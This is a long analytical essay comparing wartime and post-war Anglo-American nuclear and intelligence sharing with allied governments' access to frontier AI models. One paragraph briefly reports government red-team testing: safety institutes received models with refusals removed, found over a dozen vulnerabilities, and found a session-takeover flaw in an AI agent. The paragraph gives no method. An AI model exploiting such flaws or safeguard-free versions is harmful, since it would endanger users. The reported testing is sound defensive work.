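# What Nuclear and Intelligence Sharing Between Allies Implies for Access to Frontier AI

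## What counts as sharing strategic secrets with an ally?

A strategic secret is knowledge, or something made with it, that gives a state a military or intelligence advantage. Governments usually keep such secrets from their allies as well as their enemies. The United States and Britain are a partial exception. They agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Congress ended most of that exchange with the McMahon Act in 1946, and a treaty reopened it in 1958. Throughout this period, the two countries shared signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting and decoding communications. The United States faced a similar question about artificial intelligence in 2026, when it twice restricted and then restored allied governments' access to the most capable American models.

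### Frontier AI and who builds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing software or summarising documents. Writers differ on whether to define the frontier by a number. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold, since the boundary moves as the technology improves. Capability is the better guide for questions of allied access. A model above California's threshold stays above it even after better models overtake it, and an ally gains little from privileged access to a model its own citizens can already rent.

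Developers build these models by feeding vast amounts of data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strengths of the connections between the units, which are numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The learned weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without asking the developer.

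Most frontier models come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the weights private and let customers use the models through interfaces the companies control. Several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. In July 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when released in June, and roughly level with an OpenAI model from December 2025. The United States is therefore the host state, meaning the country whose law governs the developers. An ally that wants more access than an ordinary customer gets has to deal with the US government as well as the companies.

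### Why an ally would want to look

One reason is defence. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help an attacker break in or a defender make repairs, and a defender who sees it early has time to act. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates how much time. Two leading open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months before them, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. The estimate covers only hacking skills. It also doesn't tell us much about how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Still, if defenders have only months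 before open models catch up, a few weeks' access before release is worth having.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) suggests that advanced AI might reshape the international distribution of power, and proposes that the United States develop it in partnership with allied governments and companies. He points out that the United States already shares sensitive military intelligence with its partners in NATO and in AUKUS, the defence technology pact with Australia and Britain. It shares more with the Five Eyes, its intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If an ally were left out of a similar arrangement for AI, its armed forces could become unable to keep pace with American ones.

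Oversight also matters to allies, because a harmful model released in California can do damage in Leeds or Osaka, and the host state has an industry to promote as well as a public to protect. Both aims are in the mandate of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department formed from the US AI Safety Institute (NIST, 2025) and which is part of NIST, the US standards agency. The centre tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That page's title is the centre's new official name, though the page still lists work under the name CAISI. The change is consistent with a September 2026 order for departments to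 replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", which Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that a White House office had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally (*AP sources*, PBS News, 2026).

All this strengthens the case for a second overseer that answers to a different government. It can check the host state's findings and speak up when the host would rather not. But its position is weak. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing, in which a government body examines a model before the developer makes it public. But AISI cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model. An overseer that depends on the goodwill of the firms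 it examines has reason to be careful about what it publishes, and both the firms and their home government can deny it access.

### A ladder of things to share

"Access" can mean anything from a hint to a delivery. The possibilities form a rough ladder.

| What the ally gets | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| News that a capability exists | President Truman's remark to Stalin, then an ally, in July 1945 that America had a new weapon of unusual force | A warning that an unreleased model has shown an early sign of a dangerous ability |
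| Test results | Measurements of blast and fallout from a test explosion | Scores and findings from a government's tests of a model |
| Supervised use | Thor missiles in Britain, 1959–63, with British crews and American custody of the warheads | Testers' access to a model that stays under the developer's control |
| Methods of design and production | Warhead designs | Training methods and algorithms |
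| The finished article | A complete warhead | Model weights |
| Inputs | Enriched uranium | Advanced chips |

Truman told Stalin nothing about how the weapon worked, though Soviet spies had already obtained information about it. For AI, *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes equally limited disclosure, in which government institutes would alert one another when a model shows a component of a dangerous capability, well before it has the full capability. The paper suggests borrowing the "tearline" from intelligence reports, a portion that gives the substance of a more secret document but leaves out its sources and methods. An ally can act on such a warning without learning how to reproduce the capability.

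Test results reveal more, and allies can share them in either direction. Pistillo and Stix record that in 2024 AISI passed its results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its American counterpart under a memorandum between the two institutes, so the ally was giving the host state information about the host state's own technology. The sensitivity of such results depends partly on when they are shared. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information by whether it is proprietary and whether a leak would add to security risks. By these criteria, testing standards are safe to share widely. Pre-release test results need case-by-case judgement if they are shared after the model is public. If they are shared before then, they should go only to specially trusted allies, since a leak might show a rival company or state where to direct its research.

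Supervised use lets the ally find things out for itself. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* summarises what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about this work in 2025. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models that would comply with requests the public versions refuse, along with the reasoning of their safety monitor. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. CAISI tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found a way to take remote control of a user's session that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Such testers see far more than a customer does, but the weights do not need to leave the company, which can end the access at any time. Similarly, Britain had Thor missiles on its soil but could not fire a nuclear warhead without American consent.

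The order of the higher rungs is debatable. A complete warhead is usable at once, but its new owner learns only what can be found by taking it apart, while a design lets a country with the right materials build as many warheads as it can afford. Since 1958, American law has allowed the transfer of designs, materials and non-nuclear parts to Britain, but not complete warheads. Model weights blur the distinction because they are both the finished product and a file that anyone can copy. Thurnherr puts weights, proprietary datasets and "algorithmic secrets" in the same class of high-trust information. Inputs come last in the table, although they may involve no secret. Uranium and chips are goods, so a supplier can cut off the next shipment, but it has no such leverage over a design once the ally has read it.

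### Restricted Data and the third-party rule

Even a willing government may not be free to share a secret. In the United States, nuclear information falls into a legal category called Restricted Data, which Congress created in the McMahon Act. *Security Classification of Information* describes the Act as continuing the tight wartime controls of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the current definition as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except information the government has removed from the category. Most official secrets begin when an official decides that a document needs protecting, but Restricted Data is secret because of its subject, whoever produced it,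 so lawyers call it "born secret".

That matters for allies because a president cannot share the information with them at will. The Department of Energy's *Formerly Restricted Data* explains that when the government moves information on the military use of nuclear weapons into a looser category, the restrictions on sending it to other countries stay in force. No American statute yet treats AI research this way. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the nuclear law as a precedent for doing so. It argues that because the physical and computational barriers to building AI are much lower than those to building a bomb, compliance with secrecy would be extremely hard to monitor without a robust scheme for classifying the research.

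The third-party rule does a similar job between governments. Whoever receives shared information may not pass it to anyone else without the originator's consent. *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a report on intelligence law in the European Union, calls this the dominant principle of international cooperation. One government told the European Court of Human Rights in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that without this assurance, states might refuse to share information at all. If CAISI gave AISI its findings on an unreleased model under such a rule, AISI could not forward them to Canada's institute until the US agreed, even if AISI thought they were urgent. The rule can also keep information from courts and parliaments. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance*, which identifies the rule in a 1961 US-UK security agreement, calls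 it an obstacle to oversight.

### Who can undo a promise

A promise to share can rest on informal practice alone, as allied testing of AI largely does. Companies give AISI access voluntarily, and CAISI also works through voluntary agreements. Either side can stop the testing at any time, and an influential third party can stop it too. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. It had dropped the request by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

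An executive agreement, such as the Quebec Agreement, is a commitment that a president or government makes without the legislature's approval. It can be made quickly and secretly, which suits wartime, but a later president may abandon it and Congress can forbid what it promised. A memorandum of understanding, like the one between the two AI institutes, is usually not meant to be legally binding, which makes it weaker still.

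A statute is harder to change because only Congress can amend or repeal it, normally with the president's signature. It therefore constrains officials who might want to share more as well as those who might want to share less. But a statute is not itself a promise to a foreign government, and an ally that benefits from it has no vote on whether to keep it.

The word "treaty" has two meanings. In international law it covers any binding written agreement between states, while in American constitutional practice it means an agreement that two-thirds of the Senate has approved. The 1958 Mutual Defense Agreement, under which the United States and Britain exchange nuclear weapon information and materials, is a treaty only in the international sense. It went before Congress under the nuclear statute, and Congress did not block it. Privacy International found that the US government has been inconsistent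 in how it classifies intelligence-sharing agreements, and so in which ones it publishes. Senate approval does not guarantee that a treaty will last. A party can usually leave after giving notice, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate. Congress can also override a treaty within American law by passing a later statute, though the United States would then be in breach of its international obligations.

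The early record does not suggest that firmer legal agreements made sharing last longer. The nuclear exchange that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 had largely ended by 1946. Signals intelligence sharing between the two countries continued throughout that period without a Senate-approved treaty. This leaves open what made sharing last and what ended it.

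## What did Britain and America agree to share in 1943?

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in working out how to make an atomic bomb. Two years later the Americans were building the factories and Britain was asking to join the project. The agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec in August 1943 reflects that reversal. It gave Britain a surprisingly strong say over the bomb's use, but only a weak claim to the knowledge needed to manufacture one.

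### How Britain lost its lead

Britain's lead began with Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham. In March 1940 they wrote a six-page memorandum on uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Most physicists had assumed that a bomb would need tons of it, but Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a kilogram might be enough (Lee 2022, *Crucial?*). Their figure was far too low, though they were right that the amount needed was kilograms rather than tons.

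A committee of British scientists, code-named Maud, spent the next year testing the idea. In July 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943, and recommended continued collaboration with the United States. Churchill approved the work within weeks. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, this made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb. The project took the cover name Tube Alloys, which both governments later used for the bomb in their agreements.

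Meanwhile, British scientists were giving their results to the Americans. John Cockcroft described the committee's work to American colleagues in autumn 1940, during a mission that shared British military science without conditions. In August 1941 Mark Oliphant, a member of the committee, flew to America, ostensibly to discuss radar, and briefed physicists there on his own initiative. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, summarised the British findings for the president, as OSTI's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* recounts. Roosevelt wrote to Churchill that month, suggesting that they coordinate the work or even conduct it jointly.

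Churchill took two months to reply and made no commitment. The British thought they were ahead, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned him that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. Cherwell wrote that however much he trusted his neighbour, he did not want to put himself "completely at his mercy". Lee counts the cool reply among Churchill's graver errors in dealing with Washington. Cherwell had reason to worry about dependence, but he assumed that Britain could build such a plant itself. By mid-1942 it had neither the steel nor the skilled workers for even a pilot version. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset".

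In June 1942, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Churchill proposed that their countries pool all their atomic information and share the results equally. He came away confident that Roosevelt was willing, but the State Department's Office of the Historian has found no official record of their conversation (*Editorial Note*). American officials worked against the idea for much of the following months. That autumn the US Army took charge of the atomic project, by then called the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves.

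In December Bush offered the government's war leaders three options, in a report that the National Security Archive reproduces as *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942). The United States could stop exchanging information with Britain, exchange everything, or limit the exchange to what each side could use at once. He recommended the third. He argued that the only reason for allies to exchange military secrets was to win the war they were fighting together, and the British had said they would not build production plants during this one. The two countries would still freely exchange information on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium-235 that both were developing. Britain would get nothing on the electromagnetic method, which it was not pursuing, or from the secret laboratory for bomb design. On plutonium, the other possible bomb material,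 Britain would get scientific research but no plant designs.

The argument came largely from James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's close colleague, who had set it out in a letter the day before. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, notes that Conant also expected secrets to be easier to keep if fewer people knew them, and that both men suspected Britain was interested in post-war commerce. Bush's test applied to both countries equally, but it favoured the one building the plants, because the other couldn't "use" a plant design even if it might want one later.

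By early 1943 this was American policy. The War Department asked for British results while refusing to supply its own, as Churchill (1943) complained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*. Churchill wrote to Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, twice more on 27 February and again on 20 March, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of papers*. The British also considered building a bomb alone, but concluded they could not finish it in time to affect the war in Europe.

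The deadlock broke in July, when Bush and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, met Churchill in London. According to Fakley's *The British Mission*, they cleared up several misunderstandings and agreed that Britain should draft the terms. Anderson then went to Washington to settle the rules for exchange. Lee adds that Roosevelt renewed the collaboration in return for Churchill's acceptance of American command over the Normandy landings. If so, Britain had to make a military concession to restore the collaboration because its science was no longer enough.

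### What the five clauses promised

The preamble in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) gives three reasons for Britain and America to pool their work: the bomb was vital to both countries' safety "in the present War", joint effort might produce it sooner, and building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources.

Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. The second promise gave Britain a veto over a weapon that the United States was mostly paying for.

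In July 1945, Britain consented to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, its representative in Washington, had reported in April that the Americans planned to test a bomb in July and drop one on Japan in August. On 29 June Anderson asked Churchill for authority to agree, and Churchill initialled the request on 1 July, according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*. Wilson gave formal consent at the Pentagon on 4 July, as the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) show. American officials evidently thought the consent clause worth honouring. Churchill raised no objection, so it is not known whether a British refusal would have stopped them.

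The third promise was that neither country would pass any information about Tube Alloys to others without mutual consent. This went further than the third-party rule in intelligence, which protects only what a partner has supplied. Under the Quebec clause, the United States needed British permission to tell another ally about purely American discoveries.

The fourth clause, by contrast, favoured the United States. Because the United States was bearing the heavy cost of production, its president would decide the terms on which Britain shared in any post-war industrial or commercial advantages. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just", which left Britain with no say in what counted as fair. This was a large concession. Eight months earlier, Bush had reported that experiments had shown atomic power to be feasible, and that it might change economic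 relations around the world. The British had put the concession in their own draft, and it addressed the American suspicion that they were after profits.

The fifth clause dealt with the collaboration itself. It set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members (Stimson, Bush and Conant), two British (Field Marshal Sir John Dill and Colonel J. J. Llewellin) and one Canadian, the minister C. D. Howe. The committee had four jobs:

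- agree the programme of work in the two countries
- keep every part of the project under review
- allocate scarce materials, equipment and plant
- settle disputes about what the agreement meant

The committee did all this under the governments' control. The agreement had no voting rule and no provision for outside arbitration, so if the committee could not agree, the question would go back to the president and the prime minister.

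The same clause set three levels of exchange. Members of the committee and their immediate technical advisers would share everything, on every section of the project. In scientific research and development, exchange would be "full and effective", but only between people working on the same section. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the two sides would make whatever ad hoc arrangements seemed "necessary or desirable" for finishing the project as early as possible, subject to the committee's approval.

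The wording for large plants preserved much of Bush's December test, because it tied disclosure to finishing the bomb quickly. Britain was building no large plant, so Groves could argue that explaining one to the British would not speed up the bomb. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's article that the phrase about ad hoc arrangements gave Groves the language he needed to withhold production know-how. The restriction did little harm to Britain during the war, but it would matter a great deal if Britain later wanted its own plants, and the clause did not oblige the Americans to help with those.

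The agreement's duration raised a similar problem. Arneson argued in a State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, that the agreement's sole object was to produce the weapon as early as possible during the war. That is too sweeping, since the promises on use and disclosure had no end date and the fourth clause was about the post-war period. But his view is more defensible for the exchange of information. The fifth clause was meant to bring the project "to fruition", and after August 1945 an American official could reasonably say that this had happened.

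### Who learned what

When cooperation resumed, the British handed over many research reports, and Groves gave them his latest progress report to the president. The scale of the American project astonished the British. Fakley puts its estimated cost by then at more than a billion dollars, while Britain was spending about half a million pounds a year. James Chadwick, the Nobel laureate who advised the committee's British members, concluded that Britain should give up any wartime project at home and send its scientists to help the Americans.

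About 35 of them joined the electromagnetic separation team at Berkeley, working on a subject Bush had wanted to keep from Britain entirely. Others worked on gaseous diffusion, though all had left that programme by autumn 1944. The best-known group went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. Fakley lists 19 members, while Lee says the mission never exceeded about 30. Both figures are small compared with the laboratory's staff of several thousand.

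Its members still did important work. Frisch led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. James Tuck suggested the explosive lenses, charges shaped to squeeze a bomb's core evenly from all sides. Six of the British scientists became heads of joint groups. Groves praised their contribution but said that the United States could have managed without them, and Lee agrees that it would have built the bomb either way. This helps to explain the terms Britain got, since the Americans had good reason to want a few dozen gifted people, but not enough reason to share the designs of their plants in return.

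The limits were clearest with plutonium. Groves kept the British almost entirely out of Hanford, the site in Washington State that produced it, though Chadwick visited once. British scientists at Los Alamos could not join the groups working on plutonium's preparation, chemistry and metallurgy, but Wellerstein notes that they learned much about it there anyway. Conant had predicted the difficulty in 1942, when he warned that the line between research and development was "nebulous" and that the same people often did both. Keeping British scientists out of a plant could not easily stop them from learning about its product from colleagues at Los Alamos. The restrictions could not prevent leaks either, and one of the 19, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy.

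Canada did not sign the agreement, although it had uranium and a plant at Trail in British Columbia that was due to make heavy water, a form of water useful in some reactors. In 1942 Bush had considered whether Canada might withhold both if Washington cut off the British. He judged that losing the heavy water would slow the American programme without crippling it, but he was less sure about the ore. Canada also hosted a research group that Britain had moved there, with laboratories at Montreal and later Chalk River. In a letter to Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, catalogued by the University of Cambridge (1943), Churchill cited the country's role when he proposed giving it a seat on the committee. Yet Groves shared little American information with Canada's laboratories.

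Raw materials were easier to share. On 13 June 1944 the partners created the Combined Development Trust, a body under the Combined Policy Committee, to buy uranium ore jointly. Brown describes the aim as cornering the world's supply. The richest source was the Belgian Congo. The trust gave Britain a more lasting advantage than the exchange of information did, because the American plants would still need ore after British scientists had told the Americans what they knew and had nothing left to withhold.

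### Promises that few people knew about

Roosevelt and Churchill tried to settle the post-war question in September 1944, again at Hyde Park. They initialled an aide-mémoire, a written record of their conversation. In the first of its three points, they rejected the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's plea to both men to tell the world about the bomb and seek international control. The same point said that when a bomb was ready they might, "after mature consideration", use it against Japan. In the third, they ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

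The second point mattered most to Britain. It promised "full collaboration" on Tube Alloys for both military and commercial purposes after the defeat of Japan. On paper, this settled much of what Quebec had left open, because collaboration would continue in peacetime, again include commercial uses, and end only by joint agreement. But it did not say whether "full collaboration" included the designs of production plants.

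It also had almost no standing in Washington. Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed the paper to any member of his government. After his death in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, so Stimson had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document, which a trusted officer had flown over from London.

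Bush had guessed that something like this was happening. A few days after the Hyde Park meeting, Roosevelt spoke to him about post-war atomic relations with Britain in front of Cherwell, which left Bush unable to object. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush called this extraordinary and recalled that the president had done almost the same thing the year before. Bush and Anderson had negotiated only the wartime exchange of information. Bush had expressly declined to advise on the political and post-war clauses, and he believed that Roosevelt had accepted them without full advice from anyone else. As a result, the officials who would have to carry out those promises had little part in making them, and some already disliked them.

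Congress knew still less. Roosevelt made both commitments on his own authority, and the congressional committee on atomic energy did not learn that Britain held a veto over use of the bomb until the Truman administration told it in 1947. Because the agreement was secret, legislators had no reason to defend it or take account of it when writing laws.

Churchill was almost as secretive in London. In March 1944 Anderson suggested telling the ministers for the armed forces about Tube Alloys, but Churchill refused. Clement Attlee, the deputy prime minister, did not know in June 1945 that a bomb was nearly ready. Politicians were still arguing in 1954 about whether the War Cabinet had ever heard of the Quebec Agreement. Hansard (1954) records that Churchill pointed to a telegram he had addressed to the War Cabinet. Herbert Morrison, a member of the wartime government, replied that the Cabinet Office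 had confirmed to him that the War Cabinet was not informed. Britain did not publish the agreement's text until that year.

The arrangement therefore depended heavily on Roosevelt and Churchill, who had made it. By the end of July 1945, before the United States dropped the first atomic bomb, Roosevelt had died and Churchill had lost the general election.

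## Why did nuclear sharing end in 1946?

American officials stopped sharing most atomic information with Britain before any law required them to. According to Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill as prime minister, they told the British at the end of the war that sharing would stop until the governments agreed new terms. The talks had failed by April 1946, and that summer Congress passed the McMahon Act, which made the refusal law. The order matters because British politicians later put most of the blame on Congress.

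### "Full and effective cooperation"

Attlee went to Washington in November 1945 to keep the wartime cooperation going. On the 15th he, Truman and Mackenzie King of Canada announced that they would ask the United Nations to set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. The next day they signed a short memorandum, which they did not publish. Arneson records that they said they wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". They also agreed to keep the Combined Policy Committee and the joint ore-buying trust, and asked the committee to recommend arrangements.

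The memorandum did not define cooperation. During the same visit, Groves and Anderson signed a longer paper as a basis for replacing the Quebec Agreement. Britain would give up its veto over the bomb's use in return for a right to be consulted, and the president would lose his say over British commercial uses of atomic energy. Full cooperation would cover only "basic scientific research". In December, according to the Office of the Historian's minutes, the committee asked a small group, including Groves, to turn the paper into another executive agreement.

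Britain soon forced the question of plant designs by announcing that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, for research and for eventual industrial or military use. The American draft of the new agreement offered each country the information its programme required, which for Britain now seemed to include the know-how that Groves had withheld during the war. Arneson writes that American negotiators began to ask whether they should help build plutonium reactors in a country that would be so exposed in another war.

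They also had a legal objection. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register new international agreements with the UN, which publishes them. The Quebec Agreement predated the Charter, so the partners could keep it secret, but they might have to make its replacement public just as the UN began to discuss international control. In April the British suggested recording the terms in the committee's minutes instead of signing an agreement. The American members, with Canadian support, answered that this would still change the basis of cooperation, so the partners would have to report it.

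Article 102 was probably not the decisive obstacle. In January 1948, when the Americans wanted more of the uranium ore that Britain was stockpiling, the committee recorded a new understanding, the modus vivendi, in the same kind of minute, even though the Charter had not changed. By then the UN talks had stalled and publicity was less of a danger.

The committee deadlocked on 15 April 1946. Attlee cabled Truman the next day, arguing that "full and effective" cooperation had to mean at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of materials. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from Truman's memoirs published in 1956, prints much of his reply. Truman wrote that nobody had told him the memorandum was supposed to commit the United States to helping Britain build an atomic plant. "Had that been done," he wrote, "I would not have signed the memorandum." He also disliked how it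 would look if the three governments had called for international control one day and agreed to build another plant the next. He thought the promise of cooperation covered only basic science.

On 7 June Attlee set out what he thought the United States owed Britain. He argued that Britain had put its scientists into the American project, confident that the Americans would share what they learned, and that this had left it free to concentrate on radar and jet propulsion. He said the Quebec Agreement had regulated exchange on large plants without ruling it out, and British negotiators had said openly that their programme would include such plants. He saw no conflict with the UN, because the partners could keep cooperating until a wider system replaced their arrangement. He had little faith in that system, though, and in May had told Commonwealth prime ministers that he was sceptical of control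 through international inspectors, according to the Australian foreign ministry's copy of the record, DFAT's *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers*.

The American draft, which promised information for each country's programme, supports Attlee, while the Groves–Anderson paper supports Truman, even though Anderson had come to Washington with Attlee. Truman had the better case on plant designs, because Britain had no firm right to them even during the war. But if he meant to offer only basic science, the phrase "full and effective" was misleading.

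Attlee asked Mackenzie King to support his reading, but King avoided the question. The Canadian embassy replied in a letter that Canada gave the Americans full information about its own work, and that an American official was permanently stationed at its Chalk River plant. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, called the letter "a method of escaping from the predicament". Without Canada's support, Britain had to argue alone. Truman did not reply promptly to Attlee's June cable. He explains in his memoirs that he could not state a policy until Congress had acted, and that any bill it passed would clearly restrict cooperation with Britain.

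### From "dissemination" to "control"

Congress had been arguing mainly about who should run atomic energy at home. The Army had helped draft the first proposal, the May–Johnson bill of October 1945. Many Manhattan Project scientists opposed it because they feared that soldiers would stay in charge of their research. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how they won the support of women's clubs, trade unions and eventually Truman, who abandoned the bill. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced another bill, which put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in control.

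McMahon's bill was fairly open at first. Brown notes that it offered the prospect of some international exchange of scientific information. Wellerstein writes in *Liminal 1946* (2013) that it originally had no secrecy provisions.

In February 1946, Groves leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada to the press, which helped him against people who wanted less secrecy. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence of the ring in September 1945, and Truman, Attlee and King already knew about it when they met that November. Wellerstein writes that Groves was not very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important.

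One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the project's Montreal laboratory and later went to prison. He said he had acted out of social responsibility. Brown observes that this closely resembled American scientists' arguments for openness, so the case cast doubt on their judgement too. May's nationality probably also hurt Attlee, who was asking the United States for more secrets at the time.

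The Senate committee made large changes to the bill in April. It gave the armed forces a formal liaison committee with the new commission, created the category of Restricted Data, and renamed Section 10 from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Wellerstein attributes the new attitude to the spy scare. He adds that the scientists put up little resistance because their campaign was losing momentum and they mainly wanted a law that kept the military from running everything. He considers the secrecy rules they ended up with much worse than those in the May–Johnson bill, which would have let the commission decide what was secret, much as the Army and Navy did.

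The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 1 June. The House added the death penalty and FBI investigations of everyone with access to Restricted Data. It approved its version by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July, and Truman signed the final text on 1 August.

### What the Act prohibited

In Section 10 of the law, formally titled *An Act for the development and control of atomic energy*, the US Congress provided that "there shall be no exchange of information with other nations" about industrial uses of atomic energy until it declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed. The section also directed the commission to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, but only as far as was consistent with controlling Restricted Data "in such a manner as to assure the common defense and security".

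That exception left little for Britain. Restricted Data covered both weapons and the production of fissionable material such as plutonium, and the commission could release only what it judged safe to publish. The express ban on exchange with other nations mentioned only industrial purposes, so it was the commission's duty to control Restricted Data, backed by severe criminal penalties, that blocked sharing information about weapons and plutonium production.

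| Offence involving Restricted Data | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Disclosing or acquiring it with intent to injure the United States | Death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it; otherwise a $20,000 fine, 20 years in prison, or both |
| Disclosing or acquiring it with intent to secure an advantage to any foreign nation | A $20,000 fine, 20 years in prison, or both |
| Disclosing it with reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to any foreign nation | A $10,000 fine, 10 years in prison, or both |

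In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, "any foreign nation" included allies. An American engineer who gave a British colleague the plans for a plutonium plant, without permission and in order to help Britain, could have gone to prison for 20 years. Other sections of the act barred the Atomic Energy Commission from distributing fissionable material to foreign governments and made it illegal to take part, even indirectly, in producing such material outside the United States.

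Section 8 allowed one exception to these restrictions. A treaty approved by the Senate, or an international agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress", would override any conflicting part of the Act if it was made after the Act became law. The Quebec Agreement and the November memorandum could not qualify, because both predated the Act and presidents had made them on their own authority.

### Why the Americans stopped

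The end of the war best explains the first refusal. Once the bomb was finished, sharing plant designs would mainly have helped Britain make its own plutonium. The timing also fits. According to Attlee, the Americans stopped sharing when the war ended, months before the spy scandal broke or McMahon introduced his bill.

Cooperation continued where the United States still needed it. In December 1945 the Combined Policy Committee reaffirmed its aim of controlling uranium supplies worldwide, and in July 1946 the two governments agreed to split new ore equally. Attlee complained that the Americans were much keener to cooperate on raw materials, which benefited them, than on information, which would benefit Britain. Roitto (2015) suggests that the Americans were practising "atomic diplomacy" against Britain to strengthen their own position in the post-war world. The pattern fits this interpretation,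 although the worry about putting reactors within an enemy's reach also seems to have been genuine.

Many Americans also believed that they had a lasting monopoly. In October 1945 Truman told reporters that the science behind the bomb was "worldwide knowledge" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference at Tiptonville, Tennessee*, 1945), but he agreed that Britain and Canada could not have built the bomb themselves (Truman Library, 1945). It would have been natural for him to offer allies the science, which they largely had, and keep the engineering, which they lacked. It is hard to tell how much the belief in a lasting monopoly influenced individual votes in Congress, but it must have made strict secrecy look more worthwhile.

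The spy scandal explains why the Act was so severe better than it explains why the talks failed. Truman already knew about the Soviet network when he promised "full and effective cooperation". In March 1946, a few weeks after the story became public, the United States signed the UKUSA Agreement to share signals intelligence with Britain. American officials evidently still trusted the British with some very sensitive secrets.

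### Would Congress have exempted Britain?

According to the University of Toronto Libraries' *Origins of the Draft History*, Churchill instead believed that Congress had passed the Act because Washington did not know how closely the two countries had cooperated, and he hoped that a written history would persuade it to relax the restrictions. Hansard (1954) records him telling the Commons that he had shown McMahon the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952. In another debate that year, also in Hansard (1954), he reported McMahon's reaction: "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act."

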